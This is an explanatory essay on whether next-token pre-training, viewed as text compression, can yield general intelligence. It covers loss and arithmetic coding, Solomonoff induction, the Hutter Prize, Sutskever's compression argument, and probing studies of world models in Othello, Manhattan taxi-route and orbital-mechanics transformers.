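# Is Pre-training on Text Enough for Artificial General Intelligence?

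## What do "pre-training", "compression" and "AGI" mean in this question?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of making one. Developers feed the network trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next word better. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can, including work that nobody prepared it for.

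Researchers disagree about how far pre-training alone can go towards AGI. Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and some researchers think compression is central to intelligence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" what comes out of one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. But the leading developers do not rely on pre-training alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes the model as the result of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work together.

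### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens: common words, fragments of rarer ones, punctuation marks. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The measure of error is the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

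T is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position t, given all the tokens before it. The sum runs over all T positions.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.2, the model's penalty at this position is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, which is 1.61. The penalty would be 3.91 if the probability were 0.02, and zero if it were 1. The average penalty over the whole text is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, which means the model's average uncertainty is about that of choosing among five equally likely tokens.

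After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, then adjusts it slightly. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answer at every position, so developers can train on trillions of tokens.

### Why prediction is compression

Lossless compression means rewriting a file in fewer bits so that a program can restore the original exactly. It works by using fewer bits for likely symbols and more for unlikely ones. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a symbol (here, a token) with probability p should ideally get −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 gets about 10.

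Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, comes very close to that number of bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. A has probability 0.45, so it gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. The coder keeps that slice and divides it again for the second letter. I has probability 0.6 after A, and its slice runs from 0.09 to 0.36. The coder repeats this to the end of the string, then sends a short binary number that identifies the final slice. The receiver uses the same model to make the same divisions, and reads off each letter by checking which slice contains the number.

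Halving the width of the final slice adds one binary digit to the message. The width is the product of all the probabilities (0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 after two letters), and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The message's length in bits is therefore the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, plus a bit or two of overhead for the entire file. For example, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2 leave a slice 1/32 wide, which takes 5 bits before overhead.

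Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the loss again, but in bits rather than the natural-log units of the formula above (one natural-log unit is about 1.44 bits). Lowering the loss is therefore the same goal as shrinking the compressed file, so Delétang and colleagues are literally correct when they say that language models train on "a maximum-compression objective".

In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed a megabyte of 2026 news with Qwen3 models, whose weights were released a year earlier. Plain text takes 8 bits per byte, and the standard tool gzip reduced the news to 3.03. The smallest Qwen3 model reduced it to 0.80, and the largest of the three he tried reduced it to 0.60. Using recent news matters because a model may have memorised older text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues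 (2024) used two generations of Meta's LLaMA to compress BBC news from successive months. Both did about equally well up to January 2020. The older model, whose training text ended around that time, got sharply worse after that, while the newer one held up until its own cut-off in September 2022.

The receiver also needs the model. Greene's smallest takes up 600 megabytes, far too much to send with a one-megabyte file, and he estimates that it would beat the better standard tool, zstd, only on files of about 2.9 gigabytes or more. Sender and receiver can avoid sending weights by starting from identical untrained networks and training them in step on each chunk of the file as it is sent. The compressed size is then the sum of the losses over the training run, plus the size of a small program. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) used a variant of this method, with a small pre-trained starting point,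 to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million, including the starting weights and the decoder.

The equivalence also works in the other direction, because any compressor implies a set of predictions. Delétang and colleagues, for example, used gzip to generate text. Nobody considers gzip intelligent, so the equivalence alone cannot show that pre-training leads to intelligence. An argument for that has to rest on what very good compression requires.

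### From raw text to a finished model

Developers put a current model through several stages, which differ in the text they use and in the signal that moves the weights.

| Stage | Text | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code | Loss on every next token |
| Mid-training | A smaller, selected mix with more maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning | Loss on every next token |
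| Supervised fine-tuning | Example requests with good replies | Loss on the tokens of the reply |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | The model's own answers | Which answer people like better |
| Reinforcement learning from checkable answers | The model's own attempts at problems | Whether a program finds the attempt correct |

The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training recipe for one such family. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, 100 billion of mid-training, and a further 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long documents. These three stages produce the base model, and all training after them is post-training.

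Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, but on different text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the fine-tuning loss for OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor, as cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens only, so the model is trained to write replies but not to predict the user's questions.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it writes itself. One method uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training makes answers that this network scores highly more likely. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the second network and raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. When a program can check the answers, as in maths, no human judge is needed. The model attempts a problem several times, the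 program compares each result with the known solution, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The OLMo 2 recipe also includes a small penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was at the start of this stage.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, set the two kinds of objective side by side:

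next-token training: maximise Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a fixed corpus

reinforcement learning: maximise the expected total reward of x, where x comes from the model's own policy

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and for a language model it is the output distribution. Han and colleagues call the fixed corpus "passive data". It often contains a problem and its answer without the steps between them, and unlike the data in reinforcement learning, it doesn't change as the model changes.

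### Counting attempts

A model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% success rate per attempt has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of about 96% (1 − 0.95⁶⁴).

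An average pass@1 can hide problems that a model never solves. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test on 10% of attempts and never solves the other half. Its average pass@1 is again 5%, but its pass@64 is about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above that. Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt, which is possible for a maths problem with a known answer. A user who wants legal advice gets only one reply, so pass@1 is the relevant measure.

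### Which abilities count as general

Definitions of AGI differ. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), whom Tommy He quotes, equate intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. François Chollet (2019) defines it by how efficiently a system uses what it already knows to learn new skills. Han and colleagues identify AGI by robust, adaptive reasoning across many domains. According to the news site The Decoder, Microsoft and OpenAI have reportedly agreed on a commercial measure of progress towards AGI, a return of $100 billion. A system could presumably earn that and still score poorly on Chollet's measure.

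Three abilities cover most of what is at stake for pre-training.

- Faithful instruction following: the model does what the request asks, with all its conditions, and does not just produce text that might plausibly follow the request.
- Novel tasks: the model solves problems whose solutions do not appear in its training text in any similar form, such as sorting a list in an obscure programming language from a description of its rules.
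- Unseen environments: the model acts over many steps in a setting it has never met, say an unfamiliar game, and has to find out the rules from the results of its own moves.

Chollet's definition is mainly about novel tasks, and Legg and Hutter's is mainly about environments. Neither requires a system to follow instructions, since an agent could achieve its goals in every environment while ignoring what people tell it to do. Following instructions is the first ability on the list because people want to use these systems.

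### Three readings of "enough"

"Is pre-training enough?" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

On the prompt-only reading, a base model needs only a suitable prompt to show the three abilities. On the latent reading, the base model has the abilities but needs careful prompting, repeated sampling or light tuning to show them reliably. On the foundation reading, pre-training supplies something necessary, but further training has to add abilities the base model lacks.

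Pachocki's "harnessing" is closest to the latent reading, as is Raschka's view that pre-training gives a model knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues call their base model "a foundation on which to build", which sounds like the foundation reading. Han and colleagues doubt that pre-training provides even a foundation. They suspect that pre-training on passive data can leave a model with habits that later reinforcement learning cannot undo.

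There is no sharp line between drawing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. A thousand examples of polite answers contain very little chemistry, so a model that answers chemistry questions well after training on them almost certainly had that ability already. If the model were trained on millions of worked chemistry solutions instead, we couldn't tell whether it had the ability before or learned it from them.

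Mid-training also makes the word "alone" ambiguous. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "lacks a standard definition", and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stage is now common in leading systems. It uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, and Olmo 3's base model was released after going through it. About 8% of Olmo 3's mid-training mix consists of reasoning traces, texts that spell out the steps towards an answer, and another 6% is instruction data. Some of the traces come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and o4-mini's reasoning comes partly from reinforcement learning. When Ettinger and colleagues left both kinds of data out of a trial mix of the same size, the base model's maths score fell from 48.7 to 43.1, and its other scores also dropped. A base model that reasons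 well may therefore have gained some of its skill from another model's post-training.

Microsoft AI (2026) rejects that inheritance on principle for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, saying that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited." But chatbot text can influence even pre-training. The Olmo team chose web pages for pre-training with a classifier whose examples of good text included collections of chatbot conversations. The team disclosed this, but Ettinger and colleagues point out that most published experiments on reinforcement learning start from models whose developers don't release the pre-training and mid-training data, so outsiders can't tell what the base model had already seen.

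## Why might compressing text produce general intelligence?

The compressor gzip shrinks text mostly by finding repeated strings. The first million digits of pi contain hardly any long repeats, so gzip can exploit little beyond the fact that only ten symbols occur, and it needs at least 3.3 bits per digit. A program of a few hundred bytes can print the whole sequence, but nobody could write it without knowing that the digits are pi's. Proponents of compression as a route to intelligence generalise from examples like this, arguing that the best compression of any data comes from working out what produced it.

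### The shortest program that prints the data

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No compressor can make the file shorter than this by more than a fixed amount, the length of its decompressor. This is because the decompressor followed by the compressed file is itself a program that outputs the original file, so it must be at least as long as the shortest such program.

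Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction in 1964. Consider every predictor that somebody could write as a program in some fixed programming language. Solomonoff's universal prior gives each predictor q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of its program in bits. The probability of a sequence is then the weighted sum of the probabilities that all these predictors assign to it:

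S(x₁…xₙ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x₁…xₙ), summed over all q

Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight, so simpler predictors start with more weight. Suppose a 5-bit program treats the data as tosses of a fair coin, and a 20-bit program predicts strict alternation (0101...). The coin program starts with 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight of the alternation program. But it gives any sequence of n bits a probability of 1/2ⁿ, while the alternation program gives the alternating sequence a probability of 1. After 15 alternating bits, the two contribute equally to the sum. After 25, the alternation program contributes about a thousand times as much.

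S is at least as large as any single term in the sum. Taking logarithms gives a guarantee, which Delétang and colleagues restate:

−log₂ S(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −log₂ q(x₁…xₙ) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the number of bits Solomonoff's predictor needs to encode the data, and the first term on the right is the number q needs. If the rules behind the data fit into a million-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most a million more bits than a predictor that uses those rules from the start, however much data there is. Over a trillion tokens, that is at most a millionth of a bit per token.

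No computer can calculate S, because the sum runs over every possible program and there is no general way to tell which of them will never finish running. (AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, uses the same prior and has the same problem.) So the argument still needs a link from this ideal predictor to compressors that people can build.

### The Hutter Prize

Hutter has offered money for better practical compressors since 2006. The prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, argues that compressing data requires finding regularities in it, which is hard enough that many researchers do it for a living. Since Wikipedia covers much of human knowledge, the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia would have to "understand" that knowledge. The page adds that file size, unlike intelligence, is easy to measure.

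Entrants in the Hutter Prize compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The total includes the size of the decompressor, so entrants gain nothing by storing the text inside it. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the latest record on the prize's list, 110,793,128 bytes, in September 2024 using fx2-cmix. At least two other programs, nncp and cmix, have produced smaller totals, but they exceed the contest's limits on computing time and memory.

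In 2019, just before the contest moved to this file, the best total was 116,673,681 bytes. Winners cut that by about 5% in five years, while language models went from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The contest's limits explain much of this slow progress, which might otherwise count against the idea that compression leads to AGI. A program may use only 10 gigabytes of memory and run for about 50 hours, which rules out anything like a modern language model. Gwern's essay *Hutter Prize* calls the contest "impeccable in theory, but marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws." The Hutter Prize's rules also let entrants tune a program to this one file, even if it fails on every other, so a winning program doesn't have to be general.

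### Sutskever's two files

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to neural networks in an August 2023 lecture, "An Observation on Generalization" (transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*). He began by asking why training a model to predict unlabelled text should help with the other things developers want from it, such as correct answers. For labelled examples, there is a mathematical guarantee that a model that makes few errors on enough training examples will make few errors on new examples from the same source. He knew of no satisfying equivalent for unlabelled data.

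Let X be a huge file of unlabelled text and Y the data for the task that matters. A good compressor C should do at least as well on both files together as on each separately:

size of C(X and Y together) ≤ size of C(X) + size of C(Y)

If two files, X and Y, take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, the saving comes from structure they share. Suppose X compresses to 1,000 megabytes, Y compresses to 10, and the two together compress to 1,004. Then 6 of Y's 10 megabytes were already implicit in X. Because compression and prediction are equivalent, a model that has learned X this well will also predict Y better.

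Sutskever uses "regret" to mean how far an algorithm falls short of the best possible use of X. The Kolmogorov compressor, which always finds the shortest program that reproduces the data, has almost no regret, because it can simulate any other compressor and its output is longer by at most about the length of that compressor's code. A neural network is a kind of circuit that can run small programs, and training searches through those programs by adjusting the weights. Larger networks can run more programs, so Sutskever suggests that they get closer to the Kolmogorov compressor.

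Low regret is less reassuring than it may seem, because it means only that nobody could have got more out of X, not that X contained anything useful. Sutskever himself points out that X might be random noise. Web text certainly has a lot in common with exam questions, but it is far less clear how much it has in common with an unfamiliar game.

The step from the Kolmogorov compressor to a trained network is also an analogy, and Sutskever conceded that "lots of waving of hands" remained. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, an audience member pointed out that the order of the data affects how a network trains but makes no difference to Kolmogorov complexity. Sutskever later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

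He took his evidence from images because the behaviour of language models has a simpler explanation. A model that has learned how web text usually continues will also continue a pattern in a prompt. In 2020, OpenAI trained networks to predict the next pixel of a picture. The better a network predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could sort pictures into categories using the network's internal activity. The method reached 99% accuracy on one standard set of small pictures. On a harder set, it came close to matching the best unsupervised methods of the time.

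Jack Rae, then a team lead at OpenAI, had made a similar case that February in a talk called "Compression for AGI". His abstract, which Fu (2023) circulated in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, describes large language models as state-of-the-art lossless compressors and links better compression to more general abilities. The models are state of the art only on files large enough to justify sending the weights along with the compressed file. A pre-training corpus the size of Olmo 3's is large enough. It takes up about 24 terabytes at four bytes per token, and a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, only 0.6% of that.

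If the sender and receiver instead train their networks in step, losses from early in training count toward the compressed size too, so a network that learns from fewer examples compresses better. Compression in this sense is fairly close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is also about learning efficiently.

### Can a predictor surpass the people it predicts?

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a perfect predictor of text isn't limited to the intelligence of the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors: 8633, 89, 97. The person who wrote it could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model reads 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the next two numbers.

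Yudkowsky does not expect a GPT to do this for large primes, but he also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental results that the researchers themselves may not have been able to predict. A writer can spend hours on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed number of calculation steps per token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing a lot about them.

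Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and several commenters on the essay objected. One replied that being human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people do it better. Another pointed out that almost any task leaves room to do better than people, including chess and calculating digits of pi. These objections don't refute the narrower claim that training on text continues to reward improvement beyond human level. That claim doesn't show that a real model will improve that far, and Yudkowsky himself says it won't in the case of large primes.

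The list of primes also shows that compressing text can be easier than predicting it. A compressor that has the whole file can store 89 and 97, leave out 8633, and let the receiver multiply, so it never has to factor anything. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They assume, as most cryptographers believe, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, there is data that an efficient compressor can shrink to the theoretical minimum but that every efficient next-token predictor predicts badly, with an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the data.

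Mazor and colleagues show that compression and prediction are equivalent to within two bits for compressors that preserve alphabetical order, as arithmetic coding does. The difference between compression and prediction never arises for the ideal predictors of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, because they have unlimited computing time. It does arise for a real model, since some data may have a short explanation that a model reading from left to right has no practical way to exploit.

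### Two tests on real models

If compressing text teaches a model to find patterns in general, the model should be able to compress other kinds of data too. Delétang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight DeepMind model trained on text. They cut a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of speech from audiobooks into chunks of 2,048 bytes, and the model compressed each chunk without further training. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model's weights. PNG and FLAC are the usual lossless formats for images and sound.

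| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 for images and 16.4 for speech. The small network more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, so learning the statistics of Wikipedia is not enough to compress them. Chinchilla does better by adapting to each chunk as it reads, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

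It is hard to say how deep this goes. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a model can predict pixel values fairly well by guessing that the next number will be close to the last few. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla fill in the right half of photographs, the results were incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. It seems fair to credit the model with general pattern-finding, but not with much understanding of pictures.

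The experiment helps to answer an objection in *Will scaling work?*, a late-2023 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that Dwarkesh Patel wrote as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic says that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing the finished theory made him no more so. Likewise, the sceptic argues, the training algorithm did the compressing, and the model is only the product. But a model with fixed weights that compresses speech better as it processes more of it must be doing some of the compressing itself, although this is still far from coming up with a theory like relativity.

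*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared compression directly with test scores. It measured how well 31 public models from many organisations compressed recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. The models also took 12 standard tests of knowledge, coding and maths. All were base models with the same context limit of 1,900 tokens.

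The correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Within each of the three areas, it was about −0.95. The line predicted a model's average score from its compression alone, with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Compression of maths papers predicted maths scores much better than compression of web pages did.

This is strong evidence that compression and ability improve together among models of this sort, but weaker evidence that compression is sufficient for ability. More computing power and better data improve both, so the two would rise together even if something else produced the ability. The tests were short questions, and none of them put a model in an unfamiliar environment. We also can't tell from a line fitted to 31 existing models what happens once compression improves far beyond theirs.

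The Qwen models scored higher in maths than their compression predicted, apparently because their pre-training data included test questions, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the maths correlation. They left out fine-tuned models altogether, since these are no longer good compressors of arbitrary text. Fine-tuning can make a model more useful while making it a worse compressor.

### What average loss can hide

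The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divides the enthusiasts' argument into four claims. The first is that loss will keep falling with more computing power and data, and the second is that it could fall until only the true randomness of text remains. The third is that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have most human abilities, and the fourth is that those abilities will arrive quickly enough, as loss falls, to matter in practice. He accepts the first three but doubts the fourth, because most of the abilities we care about might appear only with the last small reduction in loss.

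A small difference in loss could accompany a large difference in reasoning ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a decisive step in some piece of reasoning. Model A gives the correct token there a probability of 0.1, model B gives it 0.9, and they are equally good at everything else. The loss at that token is 2.30 for A and 0.11 for B. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, the difference is about 0.0002. If the total loss is around 2, that is a hundredth of one per cent, and slightly better prediction of punctuation could reduce the loss by more. But on a problem with ten such steps in a row, B would get all ten right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while A would do so once in ten billion attempts (0.1¹⁰).

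In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern considers the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Picking "he" or "she" at random, instead of always correctly, adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's loss. Gwern defends pre-training and, contrary to nost, concludes that the last bits are the "deepest". Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can only reduce its loss further by getting the hard things right. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and thought a model that predicted text as well as people could replace them in any writing job.

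Models seem to have reached human level on average loss. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's Llama 3.1 on the Pile, a varied collection of text. (In English, a byte is nearly always one character.) Yet Llama 3.1 could not replace people in any writing job. The comparison with people's loss is rough, since the texts differ and people are bad at stating exact probabilities. Still, this combination of low loss and limited ability is what one would expect if a model can beat people on average by remembering names, phrases and formats, but remain behind them on the few tokens that take thought.

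The best reply to nost is probably Huang and colleagues' finding that test scores rose roughly linearly with compression across the models they studied. If abilities emerged only with the last small reductions in loss, scores should stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. But the finding covers only models that were already well trained and abilities that short tests can measure. Nost also argues that rising scores on prompted tests partly reflect models getting better at inferring the task from the prompt. He forecast that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. That turned out to be wrong, but the models that refuted it also had extensive post-training, so they don't show what lower loss alone would have achieved.

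Defenders can also point out that tokens the model predicts poorly have more effect on training. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This factor is 0.9 for model A at the decisive step in the example, and 0.01 for a common word that the model already predicts with probability 0.99. Easy tokens therefore have little effect once the model has learned them. But unpredictable tokens, such as a stranger's surname, have an equally large effect as useful ones, and the model learns nothing general from them. It takes a lot of text for rare but useful signals to stand out from that noise.

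There may not be enough text for pre-training alone to produce general intelligence. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel's sceptic estimated that a model would have to be trained on about 100,000 times more data than was available to write a scientific paper reliably. Developers have since made progress in other ways, including synthetic reasoning traces and reinforcement learning, so the estimate counts against pre-training alone more than against AI in general.

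Gwern had shared these worries. The argument for pre-training had always seemed to him "too much like a magic trick", and for all anyone knew, pre-training might have required more text than exists. GPT-3 changed his mind. He argues that networks memorise first because it is easiest, and that memorising eventually stops working when there is enough varied data. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first memorising takes less space. But there are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for any network to store, so past some point the most compact way to predict sums is to learn to add. Researchers can look for this switch inside trained networks.

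## Does predicting text teach a model about the world that produced it?

A transcript of a board game lists only the moves. A network could learn to continue it from surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, or by tracking where the pieces are and working out which moves are legal. If the argument from compression is right, a network trained on enough varied games should learn to track the pieces rather than rely on surface statistics.

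Researchers say a network has a world model when something inside it represents the state of whatever produced its data. *MetaOthello* (2026) requires only that the state can be reconstructed from this representation. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) also requires the network's predictions to depend on the representation.

### Probing and intervention

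As a network processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict a fact from these activations, such as whether a square on the board is empty. If the probe is accurate on games it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain information about that fact.

But a powerful probe might compute the board itself from activations that only record the moves. Researchers guard against this by using linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, and by trying the same probe on an untrained network. The activations might also contain information about the board that doesn't affect the output. To check, researchers change the activations until the probe reads a different board, then run the rest of the network and see whether its predictions fit the new board.

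### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) reported the first clear positive result in *Emergent World Representations*, after training a small GPT on the game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The disc on a square can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

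Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token per square. They gave it no rules and no board, not even the fact that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They also trained a version without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorised games.

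A small nonlinear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong on the trained network and at least 25% wrong on an untrained one. Linear probes got at least 20% wrong, so the nonlinear probe might have been computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled discs "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black or white, and linear probes then worked.

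*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a linear probe using these labels. A simple baseline that records where players put their discs and ignores every change of colour achieves some of that accuracy. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

Li and colleagues intervened by changing a single disc in the model's internal board. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned the legal moves for these impossible boards from its training games, so it must be working them out from its representation of the board.

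The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them represented the board layout.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is, on its own, weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where players can drop a disc into any of seven columns that isn't full. A model that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions while containing no information about the board.

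Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on driving directions from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as N or NE. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new start and destination pairs.

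They then ran two harder tests of whether a model had a coherent map. The first checked whether it accepted the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination ahead. The second checked whether it could handle detours, which the researchers created by replacing some of its turns with other legal ones. The last row of the table comes from a 2026 follow-up study of the same models.

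| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Same continuations accepted after both routes | 10% | 50% |
| Valid rides, 1% of turns replaced at random | 69% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid rides, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections identifiable from activations at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |

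Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only where a route didn't fit the real map. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, it was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was itself incoherent.

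The follow-up, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), disputes this for the random-walk model. The model's activations identify nearly every intersection, and its predictions depend on those activations. The researchers edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection one turn from its destination. For 94% of intersections, the model then chose the turn that was correct from the new location more than half the time.

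According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map but loses track of its position. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which are rare in the training data, the signal for the current position weakens and the model can mistake another intersection for it. Strengthening the correct signal after every turn raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The comparison with random errors couldn't have detected this problem, because a model that has lost track of its position doesn't make errors at random.

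The new measurements support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about the shortest-route model. Their linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but few intersections are reliably identifiable by Beckmann and colleagues' stricter measure. A network about 17 times larger, trained on 31 million near-shortest routes, reached only 17.1% on that measure. The variety of the data seems to matter more than the size of the network, because random walks include streets that short routes never use.

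Othello fits the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested a version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on tournament games. When they replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games. The tournament dataset was also far smaller, with about 140,000 games, so the difference in variety may not fully explain the gap.

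### Orbits and the law of gravity

A model might also predict events well without representing what causes them. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits.

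Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force on a planet, and had a program search for the formula that best matched its outputs. For one sample of solar systems, the force came out proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The test was fair, because the same search found Newton's law every time from the outputs of a simple predictor with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

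Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of this on the tokens. The model's input divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and didn't indicate which bins were neighbours. In training, the model learned the order of the bins too roughly to calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the raw coordinates and added some noise during training to keep errors from building up.

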